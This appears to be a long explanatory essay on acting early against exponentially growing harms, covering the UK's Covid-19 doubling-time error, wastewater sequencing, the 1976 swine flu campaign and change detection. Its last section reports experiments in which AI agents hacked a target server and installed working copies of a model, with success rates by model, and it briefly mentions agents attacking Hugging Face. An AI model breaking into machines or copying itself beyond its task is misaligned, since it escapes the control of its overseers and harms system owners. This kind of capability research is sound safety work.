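Attention to the basic reproduction number, R0, made the error harder to see. R0 is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune and no controls are in place. It has no unit of time. One early Wuhan study estimated an R0 of 2.2 from a doubling time of 7.4 days, assuming fairly long intervals between one infection and the next. Pellis and colleagues show that, with shorter intervals, a doubling time of about 3.5 days can give the same R0. Scientists could therefore agree on R0 and still differ by a factor of two on how much time was left.

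The assumed doubling time shaped what ministers expected. According to minutes published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), an adviser told them that the country was four weeks into the curve, that the peak was eleven weeks away, and that the National Health Service (NHS) would reach capacity in four to five weeks. If that modelling used SAGE's doubling time of 5 to 6 days, a doubling time of 3 days would put the peak about six weeks away and the NHS at capacity in 15 to 19 days. These conversions are rough, since growth slows before a peak.

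The same assumption appears in a paper that Whitty sent to the Prime Minister on 18 March, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) summarises. London had 800 intensive-care beds, and Covid-19 patients occupied more than 100 of them. If numbers were doubling every 5 to 6 days, as assumed, the beds would be full in 15 days. With a 3-day doubling time, they would be full in about 9 days. According to the paper, SAGE would also need two to three weeks to understand the effect of the existing measures. Even at the slower rate, London could have run out of beds before anyone knew whether those measures were enough.

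The correction came on 20 March, at a meeting of SAGE's modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O. A Manchester team, several of whose members co-wrote *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, presented data from several European countries, along with Italian hospital admissions, which depend less on testing policy than case counts do. Public Health England had separately estimated a 3-day doubling time from English data. The subgroup's statement that day, *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), put the doubling time of intensive-care cases at 3 to 5 days. The subgroup expected London to exceed its intensive-care capacity by the end of the month even if new measures began immediately, because the measures would take two to three weeks to reduce admissions.

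*UK predictions for SAGE*, a set of slides by two of the Manchester researchers, House and Hall, predicted that the epidemic would overwhelm the NHS in 10 days. That assumed an increase from 4,000 to 7,000 intensive-care beds. Without the extra beds, the estimate was 7 to 8 days. Adding 3,000 beds would therefore take an enormous effort and delay the overload by only two or three days.

The UK government closed pubs and restaurants on 20 March and imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. By 25 March, its *Planning assumptions for the UK RWC scenario* (2020) used a doubling time of 3.3 days. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, later attributed the change of advice to a doubling time of three days instead of six or seven, and to the realisation that the epidemic was further ahead than the modellers had thought (quoted on the blog julesandjames, 2023).

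The true doubling time is still disputed. Neil Ferguson led the Imperial College group that called for suppressing the epidemic in Report 9, published on 16 March. In his evidence to the Inquiry, *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), he puts the doubling time in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days and notes that Report 9 had explored values in that range. Case counts can exaggerate growth when testing expands, but Pellis and colleagues doubt that this explains their shorter doubling time, because Italian hospital and intensive-care numbers rose at similar rates. Even with a doubling time of 4 days, the table above gives almost three times as many infections on 12 March as SAGE's assumption would.

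A wrong number caused only part of the delay. Ferguson says SAGE preferred to have comparable estimates from several independent groups. On 11 February his own group published an estimate of the share of infections that are fatal, but the modelling subgroup did not report one in its consensus statement until after 1 March. Comparing independent estimates is a sensible way to avoid errors when conditions are stable, but an epidemic that doubles every 4 days grows about 27-fold in the 19 days between those dates.

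Public Health England based its risk rating on the population's current risk of infection, so the rating was still "moderate" on 21 February, although Ferguson had said in a radio interview on 12 February that a lethal global pandemic was under way.

Whitty told the Inquiry that people had struggled to grasp how quickly such small numbers would become very large, which fits the experiments on growth forecasts. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, published with the full report in November 2025, also blames limited testing, poor surveillance and misleading assurances from the health department. It concludes that it was clear by 13 March that there were several times as many cases as previously estimated. If that is right, the government had enough evidence to change course a week before the modellers settled on a new doubling time.

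### What a week's delay cost

Researchers estimate the harm caused by delay by fitting models to the real epidemic and rerunning them with earlier restrictions. *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States* (Pei, Kandula and Shaman, 2020) did this with a model of spread within and between counties, using reported cases, deaths and movement data. In the preprint, moving the observed fall in transmission one week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 deaths by 3 May, or 55% of the total. Moving it two weeks earlier would have prevented about 83%.

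The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* states that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000. According to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, the figure comes from Ferguson's team at Imperial, which compared a lockdown on 16 March with the actual one on 23 March.

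The Imperial model described in Knock (2021) divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and adds care homes and the stages of hospital treatment. It allows for chance, and the researchers fitted it separately to each NHS region of England. The transmission rate can change direction only on dates the researchers chose to match government announcements and interventions.

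If infections had kept doubling every 3.3 days until the lockdown, acting a week earlier would have made the epidemic about a quarter of the size and prevented more than three quarters of the deaths. A 48% reduction corresponds to an epidemic that only about doubled during that week, so the estimate seems to include at least some of the slowdown that came before the lockdown. The government had advised isolation and social distancing from 16 March, and many people had already changed their behaviour.

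Other models give similar results for the period before restrictions. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review, cites an estimate for China by Yang and colleagues that acting five days later would have led to 351,874 cases by the end of April, and acting five days earlier to 40,991. That is an almost ninefold difference over ten days, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 3.2 days. For Germany, the review reports that shifting social distancing by five days changed cumulative cases at least threefold, and a threefold change also corresponds to a doubling time of about 3.2 days. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the models assume exponential growth until the measures take effect, so the estimated effect of a delay largely follows from the growth rate that the modellers put in.

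Critics have attacked the English figure in particular. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, whose analysis GB News reports, argue that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as established fact. Their objection to the wording is fair, because no one can observe what would have happened if England had locked down on 16 March. An article in UnHerd (2025) goes further, citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. It concludes that one extra week of lockdown could not have prevented almost half of the deaths.

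The two percentages measure different things. An average across lockdowns includes many that were imposed late, after people had already reduced their contacts, and a late lockdown can have a small effect even if an early one would have had a large one. But the meta-analysis makit harder to credit legal orders with everything that happened after them. People stayed at home partly because they were frightened, and some would have done so without being told.

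Whether an order, official advice or fear reduced contacts matters more for the choice of measure than for the value of acting early. If contacts fall by the same amount a week sooner, the epidemic is smaller whatever the cause. The Inquiry suggests that earlier advisory restrictions might have made the mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary. But contacts might not have fallen by the same amount. On 16 March, people in Britain had seen fewer deaths than they had a week later, and they might have obeyed less. The estimates assume the same response, so 23,000 may be too high for a lockdown in mid-March.

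Comparisons between places give mixed evidence on whether acting earlier helped. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders*, an American study, found that the timing of an order changed the time to the peak by only about one day when timing was treated as a continuous variable. The regions that acted latest took noticeably longer to peak, so there may have been a date after which an order did much less. However, the study measured when cases and deaths peaked, and an early order can greatly lower a peak without moving its date much. Pellis and colleagues cite later studies that link early intervention with lower mortality.

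Some of the deaths avoided in the counterfactual might also have been delayed rather than prevented. The Inquiry's figure covers deaths only up to 1 July, and SAGE agreed unanimously on 13 March that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. Ferguson replies that Report 9 had considered repeated restrictions to manage later peaks until vaccines arrived. The United Kingdom approved its first vaccine in December 2020, so some people whose infections were delayed by nine months or more could have been vaccinated first, making the infection much less dangerous.

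The evidence suggests that reducing contacts a week earlier would have had a large benefit, probably saving thousands of lives in England, but it does not establish that a lockdown order on 16 March would have prevented 23,000 deaths.

Some governments locked down while case counts were still low. India did so on 24 March with 434 confirmed cases and South Africa three days later with 927, and neither had recorded a death. Italy had waited until it had 7,375 cases and 366 deaths. Pellis and colleagues thought that acting early might have improved India's and South Africa's chances of initial containment, despite the social and personal hardship. Ferguson says that in Britain neither SAGE nor, as far as he can judge, the government ever formally weighed the consequences of overreacting against those of underreacting.

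### Looking for unknown viruses in sewage

An earlier, clearer signal would have made earlier action easier to justify. Testing wastewater for viruses could provide one, because wastewater collects material from a whole city, including people who feel well or never see a doctor. Most existing programmes test for a fixed list of viruses. Untargeted (metagenomic) sequencing instead reads a large random sample of the genetic fragments in the water, and software searches these "reads" for anything that looks like a dangerous virus. In principle, this can find a virus that nobody knew to look for.

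Sewage contains very little of any human virus, which makes early detection by sequencing difficult. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) combined 481 samples from four earlier studies with estimates of how common 11 viruses were at the time. When 1% of the population caught SARS-CoV-2 in a week, the virus accounted for between one sequencing read in 4 million and one in 2.6 billion, depending on the study.

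They then calculated how much sequencing it would take to collect 100 reads of a new virus before a given share of the population had caught it. The table shows their estimates for a virus that behaves like SARS-CoV-2, monitored at a single site. Each row uses data from one American wastewater study, labeled by its first author. "Enriched" means that the laboratory used a commercial kit to capture fragments of about 40 known respiratory viruses before sequencing.

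| Data used | Weekly reads to detect at 1% infected, untargeted | Yearly cost at 1%, untargeted | Yearly cost at 0.01%, untargeted | Yearly cost at 0.01%, enriched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crits-Christoph | 430 million | $144,000 | $1.98 million | $69,100 |
| Rothman | 1.7 billion | $271,000 | $7.87 million | $287,000 |
| Spurbeck | 260 billion | $11.8 million | over $1 billion | not available |

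Lowering the detection level a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, brings the alarm forward by 20 days for a virus that doubles every 3 days. On the Crits-Christoph data, this costs about $1.8 million more a year per site, which is small compared with the cost of a lockdown. On the Spurbeck data, the same 20 days would cost about $1 billion a year.

Nobody fully understands why the studies differ so much. Sewers carry different amounts of rainwater and industrial waste, and laboratories prepare samples differently. Viruses that spread through faeces are easier to find, and on two of the three datasets a norovirus-like virus would cost less than $150,000 a year to detect at 0.01%. Influenza was so rare in the untargeted samples that Grimm and colleagues could not estimate its abundance well. Their cost estimates include only laboratory processing and sequencing, so a real programme would also pay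 for collecting samples and for people to interpret the results.

*Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* found that untargeted sequencing of wastewater was not sensitive enough for tracking viral genomes, and that enrichment helped. But an enrichment kit works only for the viruses on its list or their close relatives, and it may even reduce the chance of finding others. For a known threat, sewage can give useful early warning. *Wastewater sequencing reveals early cryptic SARS-CoV-2 variant transmission* reports finding new variants of concern up to 14 days earlier than tests on patients did, in a 295-day project at a large university campus and in the surrounding county.

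Untargeted monitoring at the 1% level would not have helped in Seattle. Bedford and colleagues estimated that about 0.05% of people had the virus on 1 March 2020, just after a doctor's test had revealed the outbreak. At a 3.4-day doubling time, reaching 1% would have taken roughly two more weeks. Monitoring at the 0.01% level would have detected the outbreak about a week before the test did, and perhaps earlier, since more people have ever been infected than are infected at one time.

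The case for sewage monitoring is stronger for a virus that makes people ill only long after they become infectious. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), which develops this kind of monitoring and now operates as SecureBio Detection, is particularly concerned about a "stealth" pathogen such as a faster-spreading HIV. Doctors might see nothing unusual until a large part of the population carried it. Even an alarm at 1% could then come years before the first patients became severely ill.

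### Pathogens made with help from AI

AI developers and government institutes test whether AI models could help someone obtain, make or modify a dangerous pathogen. Unlike a chemical weapon or a toxin, a contagious pathogen multiplies as it spreads, so a single successful release can cause far more harm than the attacker could have caused directly.

After a pathogen is released, its growth depends on the pathogen itself and on how people behave. Infections will keep doubling even if the developer withdraws the model or closes the attacker's account. Safeguards inside an AI system, such as refusing certain requests, therefore have to work before the first infection. If they fail, the outcome depends on the detection level, control limit and response delay, as in a natural epidemic.

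A deliberate release could also shorten the warning time. An attacker who infected people in 100 places at once would skip the first 6.6 doublings, or 20 days at a 3-day doubling time. Someone who knew which viruses the enrichment kits could capture might choose or design one that the kits would miss, leaving only the more expensive untargeted method. These possibilities are reasons to value early detection, but they don't establish how likely such an attack is or how much AI would contribute to it. The wastewater estimates come from natural viruses, and an engineered one might shed much less into sewage.

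## The 1976 swine flu campaign, early action on a signal that faded

Britain reacted late to Covid-19, but the United States made the opposite mistake with influenza in 1976. It set out to vaccinate its whole population against a new virus that had spread at a single army base, and the virus then disappeared.

### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976 several thousand new recruits arrived at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and many soon had fevers and breathing trouble. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study commissioned by the next health secretary, describes how the state's chief epidemiologist bet a senior army doctor that the cause was influenza. To settle the bet, the doctor sent throat samples to the state laboratory. Seven contained A/Victoria, the flu strain then in circulation, but three contained a virus that the laboratory couldn't identify. A recruit who also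 carried the unknown virus died on 4 February. By 13 February, laboratories had found it in five soldiers and recognised it as swine flu.

Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans, many of them young adults. The virus had since lived mainly in pigs, so hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies against it. Many experts also thought that pandemics occurred roughly once a decade, and the last one had begun in 1968.

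The army happened to have stored blood from some recruits with respiratory illness for a study of a different virus. Those samples revealed eight more cases, bringing the total to 13. Antibody tests on other recruits showed that the virus had spread much further, and officials thought at the time that it had infected as many as 500 people. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) gives a later estimate of about 230, or 142 on a stricter count.

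That winter, laboratories confirmed 301 infections with A/Victoria, mostly in New Jersey, but found no swine flu outside Fort Dix. On the base, the last known patient entered hospital on 9 February, and recruits who arrived later that month did not catch the virus. The outbreak had probably ended before anyone in Washington had to decide how to respond.

Three decades later, *Transmissibility of Swine Flu at Fort Dix, 1976* (Lessler, Cummings and colleagues, 2007) estimated that each infected person had infected 1.2 others on average (range 1.1 to 1.4), with 1.9 days between one infection and the next. Those figures imply that cases doubled about once a week and that a modest reduction in contact would have stopped the spread. Recruits trained in platoons of 50 that mixed little with one another and even less with civilians, so the virus may have run out of people to infect.

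The figure of 1.2 could be too high for the general population, because it comes from crowded barracks in a cold winter. The review *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza* lists six estimates for flu viruses that jumped from animals to people, and four are below 1, which means the outbreak shrinks. Gaydos and colleagues suggest that competition from the A/Victoria strain and antibodies that people over 50 already had may also have helped stop the virus, but nobody knows why it vanished.

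### What officials knew when they decided

On 10 March the federal advisory committee on immunisation met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), whose director, David Sencer, chaired the discussion. The members knew that the virus could pass from person to person, that most Americans had no immunity, and that a month of searching had found no cases elsewhere. In *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, Walter Dowdle, who had run the CDC's laboratory work, recalls that there was no evidence for or against a coming pandemic.

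Most members later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought a pandemic was very likely. None of them stated a number at the meeting, because they regarded such estimates as personal judgment rather than science.

Health officials also faced a deadline. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), a defence of the campaign by two of its organisers, explains that the companies would soon slaughter their roosters and then could not resume production for several months.

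The deadline applied to making the vaccine but not to injecting it. One member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone. According to a reporter who was there, nobody answered. CDC staff had already dismissed stockpiling because a vaccinated person needs two weeks to become immune, and they feared air travel would spread the virus across the country faster than that.

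The warning then lost its uncertainty as it moved up the government. On 13 March, Sencer completed a memorandum describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. It treated making the vaccine and vaccinating the public as a single decision, due within two weeks. On 15 March, the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill one million Americans that year. Before the end of the month, President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress later provided $135 million.

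### The campaign and its side effects

Vaccination started on 1 October, after a long dispute over who would pay if the vaccine injured people. Within two weeks, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after shots at the same clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. The CDC said that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 died on any given day, so some people would die soon after a shot even if the vaccine was harmless. Investigators found no link between the deaths and the vaccine, and the states resumed vaccination.

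In late November, a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis. The country had an estimated 5,000 cases a year, so one case proved little, and the CDC doctor who took the call showed no interest. More reports arrived from Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey within about a week. A survey of neurologists in eleven states then suggested that vaccinated people had a higher risk of the syndrome. On 16 December the government suspended the campaign.

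By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine in ten weeks, about twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Sencer and Millar give a total of 45 million. Early analysis put the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome at about 1 in 105,000, eleven times the risk without vaccination, and the risk of dying from it at 1 in 2 million. Among 40 million people, that is about 380 cases and 20 deaths. Meanwhile, health officials had found only one new case of swine flu, in Concordia, Missouri, that they couldn't trace directly to pigs.

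### When a weak signal justifies action

It's tempting to judge the campaign by its outcome, but nobody knew the outcome in March. Officials with a weak signal can act now or wait for better evidence. Let p be the probability that a growing harm lies behind the signal. If the harm is real, waiting lets it grow. If it isn't, acting now means paying for nothing. Acting now has the lower expected cost if

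p × (loss avoided by not waiting) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

The cost of responding to a real harm does not appear, because officials who wait will pay it too once they learn the truth.

Suppose a real harm will cause a loss of 10 if officials act today. If they wait, it doubles twice and causes a loss of 40, so acting now avoids a loss of 30. Suppose also that acting on a false alarm causes a loss of 1. If p is the probability that the harm is real, acting now has the lower expected loss when 30p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 1 in 31, or about 3.2%. Acting on the signal would be worthwhile even if 29 out of 30 such signals turned out to be harmless.

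If L is the loss from acting today, F the cost of a false alarm, d the length of the wait and T the doubling time, the threshold is

p = F / (F + L × (2^(d/T) − 1))

With L at 10 and a two-week wait, it moves as follows:

| Doubling time | Doublings while waiting | Loss avoided | Threshold if a false alarm costs 1 | Threshold if it costs 10 | Threshold if it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 days | 4 | 150 | 0.7% | 6.3% | 40% |
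| 7 days | 2 | 30 | 3.2% | 25% | 77% |
| 14 days | 1 | 10 | 9.1% | 50% | 91% |
| 28 days | 0.5 | 4.1 | 19% | 71% | 96% |

Fast growth can justify acting on very poor evidence, but only if acting unnecessarily would cause little loss. If that loss would be 100, acting requires fairly strong evidence, even against a harm that doubles twice a week.

The formula assumes that the response will still work after the wait. If the process passes the control limit in the meantime, the avoided loss includes all the harm that follows, and the threshold falls much further. The formula also assumes that waiting will settle the question. If two more weeks of data would leave officials just as unsure, waiting is worth less and they should act at a lower probability.

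The 3.2% threshold lies within the 2% to 20% range that most of the advisers had in mind. The losses in the example are invented, but they show how two advisers could reach opposite conclusions while disagreeing only about p. Nobody at the meeting stated a number, so the advisers could not discover such a disagreement.

The estimated probability also has to change as evidence arrives. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was 10% in March, and that a real pandemic strain had only a 5% chance of causing no outbreaks before October. Seven months without an outbreak would then reduce the probability to about 0.6%. Sencer and Millar point out that the lack of outbreaks was weaker evidence than this, because the 1918 virus caused an outbreak at an army post in Kansas in spring but did not spread widely until late summer. But Ford's advisers kept calling the probability "unknown", so they had no estimate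 that could fall below a threshold.

### How long to wait for a clearer signal

Statisticians have studied the same trade-off for monitors that produce a steady stream of data. E. S. Page proposed the standard method in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM test. It keeps a running score of the evidence that something has changed:

new score = max(0, old score + ln(q1/q0))

Here q1 is the probability of today's count if the change has happened, and q0 is its probability if it hasn't. Counts that fit the change better raise the score, and counts that fit normal conditions better lower it, but never below zero. That floor prevents a long quiet period from pushing the score so low that it would hide a later outbreak. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a chosen level.

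A clinic might average 5 cases of an illness a day normally and 10 a day in an outbreak. If daily counts vary randomly around those averages (a Poisson distribution), the score changes each day by 0.69 times that day's cases, minus 5. A day with 5 cases lowers the score by 1.5, and a day with 10 raises it by 1.9.

The choice of that level again trades false alarms against delay, which *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) treats as the field's basic problem. In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out how much delay is unavoidable. Let γ be the average time between false alarms when nothing is wrong. If the alarm level is ln γ, false alarms are at least γ apart on average, as *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) explains in a review of later work. The average delay in the worst case is then about

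ln γ / I

where I is the average daily rise in the score after the change. Lorden proved that for large γ no other method can do appreciably better.

The delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, so the clinic can make false alarms much rarer with little added delay. It detects the outbreak after about 3.6 days if it accepts one false alarm in 1,000 days, and after about 7.2 days if it accepts one in a million days. Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds 1.2 days.

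Lorden assumed that the daily readings are independent and that they follow one known pattern before the change and another known, fixed pattern after it. Later mathematicians extended the result to some kinds of dependent data. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) allows for uncertainty about both patterns, but its test generally detects a change more slowly than a test designed for the correct patterns.

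A self-amplifying harm breaks the last assumption, because its signal keeps getting stronger. While the extra cases are few compared with the normal number, the evidence from each reading rises with the square of the excess, so each doubling of the outbreak makes a day's data about four times as informative. Going from one false alarm in 1,000 days to one in a million requires twice as much total evidence, but with a growing signal the second half arrives in half the outbreak's doubling time. The delay now grows with the logarithm of ln γ, which is slower than growth with ln γ itself.

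This holds only if the monitor can register the growth. If a laboratory can process only a fixed number of tests, the daily count levels off while the outbreak keeps doubling. The stricter alarm at the clinic would again go off 3.6 days later, and if the outbreak doubles every 3 days, it would be 2.3 times as large by then.

Minimising average delay can also be the wrong goal, because a test that usually warns in time may still miss the control window too often. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) notes that the usual criteria may not be appropriate when a detection after a fixed period comes too late to prevent a large loss. In that case, it's better to maximise the chance of an alarm within the window.

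CUSUM would have suited the search for vaccine side effects, since doctors knew roughly how many cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome to expect. It would have helped much less with the Fort Dix decision, because nobody had seen a comparable outbreak before and so nobody could calculate how often one leads to a pandemic.

### Why almost any alarm can seem worth heeding

The rule for weak signals becomes unreliable when the possible loss is enormous and poorly known. Sencer wrote in his memorandum that the 1918 pandemic had killed more than 400 of every 100,000 Americans, or about 1 in 250. The vaccine carried a 1 in 2 million risk of death from Guillain-Barré syndrome. If the vaccine worked perfectly, vaccinating everyone would save lives on average as long as the chance of another pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918 was above 1 in 8,000.

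Almost any new flu virus might pass that test. Neustadt and Fineberg note that some advisers may have seen a 2% chance of spread and, separately, a 2% chance of great severity. The combined chance would be 1 in 2,500, still more than three times the threshold. Mathews reasoned similarly. He told them that one had to assume a probability greater than zero, and that this was enough for action if there was time.

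The calculation compares vaccinating everyone now with never vaccinating anyone. Officials could also have made the vaccine and waited to use it, which would have kept most of the protection without exposing 40 million people to the side effects. The loss on the left-hand side of the rule has to be the extra loss from waiting, which may be a small part of a pandemic's total damage.

Even with that correction, the rule needs a realistic p, and monitoring many things makes most alarms false. If each of 100 monitors gives one false alarm in 1,000 days, together they give one every 10 days. If a real event happens once in 50 years and the monitors together give two false alarms a year, only 1 alarm in 101 is real. If acting on a real alarm avoids a loss 30 times as large as the loss from acting on a false one, officials should ignore an alarm that has no other evidence behind it. If the loss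 avoided is 150 times as large, they should act on every alarm.

That second conclusion depends on each false alarm causing the same loss as the one before. Over 50 years, false alarms would cause a total loss of 100, and acting on the real event would avoid a single loss of 150. If the false alarms made people ignore half of the instructions when the real event came, acting would avoid a loss of only 75, which is less than the 100 lost to false alarms.

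Nobody has measured how much trust the 1976 campaign destroyed. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that it damaged the CDC's reputation and would make the agency's next proposals for preventive medicine look like crying wolf. They quote a television reporter who said journalists had regarded the CDC as one of the last federal agencies above suspicion. But they think the effect on the general public was small, and that many people may have first heard of flu shots through the campaign. Trust was already limited before the side effects appeared. A Gallup poll at the end of August found that 93% of Americans had heard of the campaign but only 53% intended to get vaccinated.

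Sencer and Millar accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate, but argue that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake. They compare the campaign's direct cost of $137 million with the far larger cost of a pandemic. That comparison leaves out the people the vaccine paralysed and any loss of trust. But discounting a real signal can do far more harm than acting on one that fades, as Britain's delay in 2020 showed. People also discounted real signals in 2026, in the case of the OpenAI agents that attacked the software platform Hugging Face.

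### Preparing first and acting later

Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that the government should have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to inject it. It could have ordered the vaccine in March and started mass vaccination only after a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They also wanted advisers to answer Alexander's question in advance by listing the evidence that would make them change course.

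The same rule can show how much this helps. In the example with two doublings, suppose that preparation adds 0.1 to losses but shortens the response, so that the harm grows by only half a doubling during the wait. If the harm is real, officials who prepare and wait lose about 14 instead of 40. Preparing is then better than doing nothing if the probability of harm is above about 1 in 260. Acting at once is better than preparing and waiting only above about 18%, because it saves a further 4.1 if the harm is real and loses a further 0.9 if it isn't. For most probabilities from 2% to 20%, officials would do best to prepare without vaccinating.

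Kilbourne rejected stockpiling, and in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* he still defended immediate vaccination as the position best supported by the science of the time. Whether a stockpile would have worked depends on how quickly the country could have used it. Leading sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months of a new outbreak. Adding two weeks for immunity to develop gives a response delay of about 74 days.

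Suppose the trigger was a second outbreak with 500 infections. At the growth rate that Lessler and colleagues estimated, it would have doubled about ten times in 74 days and reached roughly 600,000 people, or 0.3% of the population. A stockpile would have been good enough. But if each infected person had passed the virus to 1.4 others instead of 1.2, the doubling time would have been just under 4 days. The outbreak could then have doubled almost 19 times, enough to reach the whole country before vaccination was complete.

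The CDC staff were therefore right to worry about speed, but vaccinating everyone in advance wasn't the only solution. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller suggested asking the military to work out how to vaccinate the country in two to four weeks. With four weeks for vaccination and two for immunity to develop, even the faster virus would have reached only about 850,000 people. Nobody followed up the suggestion. Preparing properly would have meant organising clinics and staff as well as stockpiling vaccine.

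A trigger can also be badly chosen. Inside Story reports that after the 2009 swine flu pandemic, two Canadian doctors complained that the World Health Organization had followed its existing plans too rigidly. They argued that it had dropped severe disease from its definition of a pandemic shortly before a virus appeared that met only the new definition. A trigger based on spread alone will go off for a mild virus, but, as Neustadt and Fineberg acknowledge, one that requires proof of severity can't go off until people have died.

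Officials may find it hard to hold back once they have prepared. One of Sencer's colleagues warned him that if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator, the public would conclude that the government had done nothing. Announcing a trigger in advance gives officials some protection against this accusation, though probably not much during a real pandemic.

Separating the two decisions is a good way to handle false alarms when preparation is cheap and the second signal arrives early enough to use. It makes most false alarms less expensive and exposes fewer people to the side effects of the response. Officials still don't know p, however, and preparing for every alarm from 100 monitors would still cost a lot. The process must also be slow enough for a second decision, which was true of swine flu at Fort Dix but not of Slammer.

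## AI agents that copy themselves

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands on a computer. If an agent broke into another machine and installed a working copy of itself there, the copy could do the same, and the number of agents could double repeatedly, as the number of machines infected by a worm does. The worms Code Red and Slammer each exploited one flaw, so a single patch protected a machine against each worm, but an agent can look for a different weakness on every machine it reaches.

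### What a working copy needs

The largest part of an agent is the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, which take up about 119 gigabytes. The copy also needs software to run the model, a prompt that states the task, and a harness, the program that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. The new machine must have disk space for the weights and graphics processors (GPUs) with enough memory to run them. The agent must first get into the machine with enough rights to install software.

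Agents that run on Claude or GPT models face one more obstacle, because the developers keep the models' weights on their own servers. An agent that uses such a model over the internet has no weights file to copy. To copy itself, it would have to steal the weights or install another model in their place.

The process amplifies itself only if agents and their copies keep making copies. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) count a new system as part of the population only if it can help add more. Starting from one agent, ten rounds of copying result in only 11 agents if each makes one copy and then stops, but 1,024 if every agent makes a copy in every round.

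### Palisade Research's experiments

Earlier tests either gave the agent access to the second machine or studied break-ins separately from self-copying. In May 2026, Palisade Research tested both together. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) describes more than 1,000 runs. In most of them, a GPU server hosted two isolated environments that behaved like separate machines. One held the agent, and the other ran a web application with a deliberate flaw. A single prompt told the agent to break into the target, find its login details and set up a full copy of the model and harness there. The agent then worked without human help. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a test request.

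Air and colleagues also tested Claude and GPT models, which had to install the weights of Qwen3.5-122B because they had no access to their own. The success rates below leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs refused | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 14% | 6 of 37 | 16% |
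| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 10% | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 56% | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 62% | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 4% | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 0% | 4 of 31 | 13% |
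| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 19% | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The samples are small, and 16 successes in 48 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 47%. Qwen3.5-122B's rate falls from 19% to 7% if refusals count as failures. Excluding refusals makes sense when assessing the risk from a deliberate attacker, who can remove an open-weight model's refusals by training it further. The lower figure is more relevant for an agent that nobody has tampered with.

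Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, almost entirely because it got better at copying. Opus 4 took control of the target in every run, but it moved the weights across in only 8 of 36 and got a copy working in 2. Opus 4.6 moved the weights in 35 of 36 runs. Most of Qwen3.5-122B's runs also failed after the break-in, often because it didn't hand the copying over to a second agent properly. Air and colleagues attribute the failures after that handover mostly to transfers timing out and agents running out of working memory. Those are ordinary engineering problems, so a better harness might raise the success rates without a better model.

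The 81% is how often Opus 4.6 installed Qwen. Each new copy would have Qwen's ability, and Qwen's own rate was 19%, so a population that Opus 4.6 started would grow at Qwen's pace from the second generation on.

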